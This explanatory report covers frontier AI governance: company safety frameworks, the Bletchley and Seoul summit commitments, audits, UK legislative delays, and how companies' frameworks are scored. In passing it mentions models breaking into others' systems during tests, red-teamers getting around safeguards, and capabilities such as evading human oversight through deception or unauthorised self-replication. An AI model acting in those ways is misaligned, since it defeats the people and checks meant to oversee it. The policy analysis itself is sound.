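# Company safety measures in the governance of frontier AI

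## Company measures and government rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems developers build on them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes anything no more than a year behind the best. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

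Company measures and government rules both govern what frontier AI companies do. Company measures are the steps a single developer takes to make its own models safer, such as testing, security, internal oversight and decisions about release. Government rules are laws, regulations and agreements between governments. In the United States, they also include the laws of individual states such as California. Company measures and government rules have increasingly overlapped since 2023, when the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and made measures by individual organisations one of its five objectives. The government then welcomed voluntary measures "on an interim basis", while understanding of the technology improved, but did not settle what should replace them or when.

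### What the developer controls

A government that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous is at a disadvantage compared with the developer. The developer sees the model first and can test it during training. It also holds the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer also usually decides when to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions.

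*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate, and each makes companies' own safety measures more important. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so somebody has to look for them before release. Misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, so much of the protection has to go into the model and the service around it. Models can also spread quickly, and nobody can recall leaked weights.

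Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by these two bodies revealed problems that the developers then fixed. But outside testers need access from developers, who usually grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

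The main reason not to leave safety to developers is that the company judging whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money by releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. Their view carries some extra weight because the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

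Developers do not have full control over the release of their models. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the controls a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the federal government had vetted, Stratfor reported. In both cases, officials restricted models that already existed.

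### One model through a safety framework

Developers set out most of their safety measures in a safety framework, a published document that states which severe risks they test for, at what point those risks become unacceptable, and what they will then do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that then existed. The frameworks differ considerably in their details, but an invented example shows how they usually work. Suppose a company called Alder is training a model called Alder-4.

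Alder's staff first describe a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to severe harm. In this one, a criminal group with ordinary programming skills uses Alder-4 to break into a water utility and shut it down. Cyberattack is one of the three threat models that METR found most often, along with help in making biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Alder sets its threshold at the point where the model "lets a person without specialist training carry out a complete intrusion into a defended industrial network". Nobody can measure that capability directly, so Alder uses a test result as a proxy, namely success against at least three of ten replica networks. Real frameworks often have more than one threshold. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR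 compared has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them during development as well.

Then Alder runs an evaluation, a test of what a model can or tends to do. The testers use a copy of Alder-4 that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, give it hacking tools and allow it several attempts at each network, because a less thorough test would understate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. METR found a commitment to this kind of full effort, known as capability elicitation, in seven of the twelve frameworks. Alder-4 gets into four of the ten networks, so it has crossed the threshold.

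Alder now has to apply safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that reduce the risk. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with intrusions, adds a second program that watches conversations for signs of an attack, and reserves the strongest security functions for customers whose identity it has checked. It also moves the model's weights to a better-protected system, because a thief could train the model to stop refusing. Alder then pays outside specialists to spend three weeks trying to get around these safeguards. They succeed in the first week, but not again after Alder closes the gap.

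The release decision comes last. The safety team reports to an internal committee, the committee recommends release with the safeguards in place, and the chief executive agrees. If the specialists had kept getting through the safeguards, Alder's framework would have required it to withhold the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison set a similar condition for deployment. The decision can also become outdated, because new tools or further training can change what a system can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks.

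Alder made every choice in this story. If it had set the threshold at five networks out of ten, it would have released the same model, with the same test result, without the extra safeguards. The score of three out of ten measures what the model can do, but not how likely a disaster is, which also depends on how often anyone would try and how much damage would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, and that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain.

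### Instruments in order of legal force

The legal instrument behind Alder's framework determines who can hold the company to it. The table lists five such instruments, from the legally weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Governments, in negotiation | Usually nobody with power to inspect a company | Diplomatic embarrassment |
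| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes together with a government | The company itself, outside researchers, or an auditor it hires | Reputation, and perhaps customers |
| Code of practice | Experts and officials, under a law | The regulator responsible for that law | A harder job of proving compliance, and the law's own penalties if the proof fails |
| Statute | A legislature | A regulator, a public prosecutor or a court | Fines or court orders |
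| Licence | A regulator, with powers from a legislature | The regulator, before the company may act | No permission to go ahead, and penalties for going ahead without it |

A summit declaration records what governments agree on. It can list steps companies should take, but companies are not parties to it, so its effect comes mostly from what others base on it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit of 2024. Voluntary commitments can still include fairly elaborate oversight. Under an accord with the White House, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a review of their compliance by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI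 accord on Thursday*. However, the companies choose the auditor, and no statute makes the deadlines binding.

A code of practice is a detailed text that companies may sign to show that they meet a more general legal duty. The main example is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the EU's AI Act. One of its measures requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

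A statute binds a company whether or not it agrees, but may let the company decide what the duty requires. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework, in which the developer defines the thresholds. If this law applied to Alder, the company could breach it by ignoring its own three-out-of-ten rule, but choosing five out of ten at the outset might well be lawful. The table is therefore ordered only by legal force, since a company may promise more in a voluntary framework than any statute requires.

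Under a licensing system, a company may not develop or release a model until a regulator approves it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in 2023 as one way to secure compliance, but warned about stifling innovation. The US government's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this clause as the most important one.

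Critics say practice has gone the other way. The administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in August, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June gives that reading some support, since the company went along with the process despite saying it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The framework's text would settle the question, but it was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed even the range of models covered among the unknowns. A true licence has published conditions and a known penalty. Informal pressure may stop a release just as effectively, but it leaves a company with no rule to cite when it disagrees.

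### Compliance and adequacy

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own safety framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps risk acceptably low (an adequacy review). Alder could test for cyberattacks exactly as promised and pass the audit, yet fail the review because it never tests for help with biological weapons.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) prefer "review" for checks against a company's own promises and keep "audit" for checks against legal duties. "Compliance audit" covers both here, because in each case the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework says.

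Answering that question takes more than reading the framework. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into a control that an auditor can check. For Alder, "we test before release" would become a signed report dated before the release. In the lightest review they describe, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company says publicly that a review took place. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts examine internal records, staff interviews and the systems themselves every twelve months, and the company publishes a summary. Employees sometimes tell an outsider what they have not told their managers, though others may censor themselves.

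Outside reviews cost money and take up staff time, which burdens small developers most, and they risk exposing company secrets. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a security compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's stored data. They think companies can manage this risk by logging what reviewers read and limiting what each reviewer can see.

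An adequacy review is harder because the reviewer must judge how much risk is acceptable, and the field has few settled standards for this. Outsiders have begun to review adequacy using public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks against a fixed list of criteria. Such a score can reveal a missing risk or a vague threshold, but not whether the company's staff follow the framework.

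Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs, with access to non-public information, and propose four levels of assurance to show how far readers can trust a result. The first level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on the company's own statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, for now, outside checks of compliance are limited and no standardised external audits exist. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026).

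### Four questions for every case

The name of an instrument says little about how tightly it binds a company. Four questions say more:

1. Who sets the standard? Under a statute such as California's it may still be the company, which then has a legal duty to keep to a line of its own choosing.
2. Who checks? It matters what the checker can see and who pays for the work, and also whether the check concerns compliance, adequacy or both.
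3. What does a breach cost? A penalty has to be weighed against what the company would gain by releasing a model early.
4. Can the company change its promise? A developer that may rewrite its framework just before a threshold binds need never break it. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

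## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Two months earlier, the UK government had set five objectives for them:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
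2. a process for international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks
3. "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety"
4. areas for joint research, such as evaluating models and developing new standards
5. a demonstration of how safe development would allow people everywhere to benefit from AI

The third objective concerns what a developer does inside its own company. Government rules come under the second, which mentions national frameworks. The host did not rank the two. The word "appropriate" left open how much a company should do and who would decide.

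The UK government welcomed voluntary measures "on an interim basis" because "our understanding of the technology continues to evolve". This is reasonable, since a legislature that writes a test into law before anyone knows what the test measures may be stuck with a bad rule for years, while a company can revise its own policy in weeks. But understanding of a fast-moving technology never stops evolving, so a government could give the same reason indefinitely.

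### What each group should do

The first day began with four roundtables on risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and effects on society. Four more then discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. The UK government published the briefs for all eight in its programme and the chairs' conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

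Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, chaired the session on developers. Its brief resembled the contents of a safety framework: risk thresholds, risk assessments, advance commitments to safeguards, and internal accountability. She reported significant progress by companies but said their policies needed to develop further within "months, not years". Participants also wanted every frontier developer to strengthen its cybersecurity and provide data on how people use its systems. In her summary, Donelan called company policies "just the baseline" and said governments still needed to set standards and regulate.

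Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI led the session on national policymakers, which was meant to cover monitoring, licensing and open-source models, among other topics. She reported that regulation and innovation had to advance together, and named product safety laws and sandboxes (schemes that let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision) as useful policies. She did not mention licensing in her conclusions. She also reported that governments first needed to understand frontier capabilities better and had yet to work out what the new AI safety institutes would do.

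Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who chaired the session on the international community, said countries' priorities for the next twelve months should be to develop a shared understanding of capabilities and risks, coordinate their safety research and evaluations, and form partnerships to spread the benefits of AI. He expected existing forums to advance this work and proposed no new international body.

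The scientists' session was blunter. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, reported that "current models are not the answer" and called for research on designs that are safe from the start and have off switches that nobody can remove. She also wanted the burden of proof to stay with the companies selling AI, and scientists to design the tests. This standard is much stricter than the one in Donelan's session, because a developer that could not demonstrate safety would presumably be unable to sell its AI.

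Donelan's group had the most concrete conclusions and the only deadline, probably because several companies already had policies to discuss, while the policymakers had no draft law. None of the conclusions were binding. The government published them as chair of the summit and stated that they were not UK policy.

Participants left the harder proposals for later summits. The UK government recorded that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing "in due course". Others suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before deployment, or that governments should test models early in training. Participants in the session on loss of control had gone further and raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development. According to Computer Weekly's review of the first day, trade unions and civil society groups outside the summit called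 it a "missed opportunity", partly for concentrating on speculative future risks and neglecting present harms.

### Emerging processes for frontier AI safety

Five days before the summit, the UK government made the third objective more specific by publishing *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The document lists 42 practices, grouped into nine "processes". Six of the nine follow commitments that leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023. The government described the list as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, recommended no particular combination, and warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable.

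Responsible capability scaling comes first in the paper and most closely resembles a safety framework. It has seven practices. The developer assesses risks before training and release, and continues to monitor them. It sets thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards at each one, and assesses the remaining risk. It adapts the safeguards to each stage, since even a model that only staff can use may be stolen. It prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It shares its methods with governments and other AI companies, and it combines internal accountability with outside verification.

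The officials wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. They admitted that the science of evaluation could not yet support such thresholds for every risk. One of their remedies was a buffer, a lower threshold that triggers safeguards well before the model reaches the level that causes concern. For Alder, the invented company from the previous section, this might mean adding safeguards after two successful intrusions instead of three.

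The four evaluation practices for developers are testing for several kinds of harm, repeating the tests from before training until after release, giving independent evaluators access, and helping to improve the methods. The advice is to give these evaluators enough time, a version of the model without safeguards, and the means to fine-tune it, or train it further, to see what others could turn it into.

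The three practices on reporting cover general information about risk management, information about particular models, and decisions about who receives which information. Before a large training run, a developer would tell the government how much computing power it planned to use and explain why the run posed no unacceptable risk. A licensing authority would ask for much the same information, but the paper does not propose giving governments the power to refuse permission for the run. Developers would also report security incidents and near misses.

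The list of security practices is the longest, with eight. Under these, a company protects its systems and supply chain, keeps track of valuable assets such as model weights, follows new threats, plans for incidents, and monitors its systems for signs of attack. It also helps customers use its products securely, combines digital security with protection of buildings and staff, and guards against insiders. Three further practices deal with flaws that outsiders find. The company sets up a process for handling them, makes them easy to report, and agrees on how to disclose them. Ordinary software firms often publish a flaw after fixing it, but the officials noted that nobody may know how to fix a flaw in a model, and publishing it could then mainly help attackers.

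The paper suggests research into ways of identifying AI-generated material, watermarks that survive editing, and databases of what models have produced. It acknowledges that people can get around every known method. It also lists four research practices for companies: studying safety, building defensive tools, working with outsiders on the social effects of their systems, and publishing the results unless doing so would cause harm.

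Six practices address misuse after release. Developers look for patterns of misuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to avoid harmful answers, and restrict suspicious users. They also prepare to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency, and check whether their safeguards still work and how much they burden legitimate users. Most of these practices depend on people using the model through the developer's own service, so a company that releases the weights gives up much of its control over misuse.

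The last four practices are to collect training data responsibly, audit it before training, remove harmful material or take other precautions, and let outsiders examine the data. The officials added that filtering has limits, because a model may work out information that the developer has removed.

The paper covers more than many later frameworks, but it is a weak standard for companies. It sets no minimum requirements or timetable, provides for no inspector, and leaves each company to judge which practices apply to it.

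### The companies' policies and their scores

Donelan had asked leading developers in September to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's announcement *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. They did so on 27 October, the same day as the official paper. The announcement names six companies, but the government's collection of the policies has seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

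Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared six of the policies, leaving out Inflection's, with the 42 practices. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two checked each score. A company received two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed, so the maximum was 84 points.

| Company | Score | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
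| Anthropic | 82% | The only published policy on responsible scaling | Audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | A dedicated team that handles requests to use data | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security controls | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
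| Meta | 48% | Research on risks | Security of weights and prevention of misuse |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that no company met more than 82% of best practices. This interprets their own scale loosely, because a company that "maybe" met every practice would score 50% without clearly meeting any. They also treated the list as best practice, although the government's announcement said that best practice for frontier AI did not yet exist. The reviewers acknowledged that Meta's low score partly reflects a real disagreement over open weights. Anthropic lost points because it apparently read the section on data as a question about users' data.

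The results for individual practices are more informative than the ranking. None of the six companies let outsiders examine training data in the way the paper described, and none met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse, including rapid withdrawal of a model. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too vague. Five had not published a scaling policy, so there was little to assess on thresholds and pauses.

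The exercise still let outsiders compare the companies' statements, though not their conduct, line by line within days. A private assurance to a minister would not have allowed this.

### Responsibility on paper

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The signatories also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The governments resolved to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that these might differ from country to country. A government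 could therefore honour the declaration with either a strict law or voluntary guidance for companies.

A smaller group produced a more detailed statement the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, without China, along with ten companies or company divisions, including Mistral AI and xAI, neither of which had published a policy in October. Under the statement, developers devise and conduct safety tests and find technical ways to reduce the risks. Governments are responsible for the overall framework, including standards, and have an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. Governments also planned to build up their own testing capacity and share results where they safely could.

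The minister Paul Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that the summit's statement was a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release. The statement's wording is more cautious. Participants "recognised" and "acknowledged", and governments made plans "depending on their circumstances". The statement also does not settle what happens if a government's testers find a dangerous capability and the developer wants to release the model anyway. Without a law, the decision to release remained with the developer.

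The emphasis on the developer's home country became a practical problem for the UK, because most frontier developers are American and their government can forbid them to give a foreign institute the access they promised. The US administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October 2026, AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

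### The host's own legislation

In his statement of November 2023, Scully also promised to support international agreements with "a robust domestic regulatory framework for AI". The Labour government that followed was more specific. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, it promised to seek a law that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". About twenty months later there was neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026).

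The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported in 2025 that the UK government had planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. The bill would have turned the voluntary offer made at Bletchley into a legal duty. Ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, proposed a broader law, also covering copyright, for the next parliamentary session.

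Kyle had promised to consult "shortly" on the legislation, but more than a year later his department had not done so, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness criticised even the narrow version of the bill, complaining that the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would do little about systems already in use. By December 2025, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The following month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a timetable in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

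In May 2026, Narayan told the Commons that the government relied instead on AISI, a growing industry of AI assurance firms and "robust regulation at the point of use", as Westminster Brief records. Under this approach, existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, so no single statute has to anticipate every application. This suits a faulty hiring tool better than a frontier model, because the most important decisions about a frontier model (whether to train it, how to protect its weights, when to release it) come before anyone uses it. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 UK regulators with responsibilities for AI, none of them dedicated to it.

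In August 2026 Narayan said that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Still, the government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator, citing the "scale and seriousness" of the threats that AI poses to human rights, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. This law would be much broader than the one in the King's Speech, which concerned only the developers of the most powerful models. The breadth would address the complaint about "tomorrow's models", but it would also give ministers more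 to negotiate, and Kyle's broader bill had already failed to appear.

That month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a narrower measure, a private member's bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict its "precursors". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by an AI system's capacity to seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" targeted action. Private member's bills rarely become law without government support.

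On 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims of an incident, and not to the companies whose models caused it.

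According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, during the UK's presidency, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He has also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, much as his predecessors did in 2023.

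## The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. At Bletchley Park six months earlier, the UK government had only offered developers a list of practices to choose from. In Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

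The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai as signatories. Nine are American and one, Zhipu, is Chinese. According to METR, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The government last added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

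### What the companies promised

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Five of the eight fall under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks.

A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also take account of tests by independent evaluators and by its home government, meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered.

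The company then sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. It monitors how close a model is to crossing them, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of intolerable situations. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Before Bletchley, UK officials had wanted thresholds that different observers would agree on, but the Seoul text leaves open who should be able to assess this.

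Companies must also explain which safeguards, including security for unreleased weights, will hold risk within the thresholds, and they must keep improving their methods. They may continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

For Alder, the invented company from the first section, this could mean ending work on Alder-4. But Alder sets its own threshold, so it could technically keep its promise by choosing one that no model ever reached. Some signatories also left part of the promise out of their frameworks. A third of the frameworks that METR compared had no conditions for halting development.

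The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment. Companies are to keep the first five commitments by reviewing their internal governance and assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. They don't have to appoint a risk officer or hire an auditor.

Under the third outcome, transparency, companies agree to report publicly on how they implement the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details they withhold with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could meet this last commitment by stating that it commissions no adequacy reviews or compliance audits.

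The signatories also affirmed existing best practices. These include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, and public reports on what each model can and cannot do.

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. Each company chooses which severe risks to cover, where to set its thresholds, whom to invite as testers and how much to publish. In practice it also decides which of its models count as frontier AI, and the commitments cover only those. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it considered the model "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

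Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. The text names no inspector and sets no penalty. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

### Shared thresholds from governments

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union set out their own plans in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, and gave two examples. A model might help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological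 weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

China's government attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex (2024) notes.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan said that companies would establish thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

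Suppose governments had agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it lets an untrained person break into a water utility. Alder could no longer decide for itself whether that capability was dangerous. It would still have to define a test for the capability, such as three successful intrusions in ten attempts, then choose safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk was tolerable. Its competitors would have to use the same definition, so no company could gain an advantage by adopting a looser one. The companies' text allowed for such an agreement by stating that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which their home governments belong.

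The companies' and governments' thresholds were both due before the Paris summit, so companies could not wait for the governments' version. The companies had committed to publish finished documents, while the ministers had stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration". Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the thresholds had no common, precise definition. The Paris summit did not produce one either, and companies set their own thresholds.

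The ministers also recognised that governments have a role in setting up risk management frameworks in their own countries and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there. This gave the ministers a reason to legislate but did not oblige them to.

### Who published a framework

About eleven of the twenty signatories met the Paris deadline. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written before NVIDIA published its framework, lists eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. By March 2025, METR counted twelve.

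The deadline probably made a difference. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts, the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. That implies only about five had one at the start of the year, so most of the increase came within weeks of the summit.

The number of signatories with a published framework then stopped rising. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still counted twelve and named six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two are harder to classify. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

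The latest full count is still twelve out of twenty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The index does not cover the other four.

The signatories had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' pledges, checked the original sixteen shortly after the deadline and found that most had not fulfilled every component. Meta and xAI fell short even though both had published something.

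### What the scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

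The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They aren't comparable with the 82% that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Anthropic in 2023, because those reviewers measured policies against the UK government's menu rather than the standards of mature industries.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. Much of the weakness therefore comes from companies failing to adopt what a competitor has already promised. This is clearest in governance, where the best answers together would earn 75% but the median framework gets 20%. In risk analysis, the best answers reach only 39%, which suggests that the methods themselves are still immature.

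Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk not already on its list. No company scores 25% or more on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum severity and likelihood of harm it will accept. Without a stated tolerance, readers cannot tell why a company set a threshold where it did. Seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's describes in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer.

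The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. The experts based their grades on evidence the institute had collected. The table shows SaferAI's overall scores beside the experts' grades for safety frameworks.

| Signatory | Score, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
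|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | no framework | F |

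Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both columns, but small differences further down mean little. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking because its framework has more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety.

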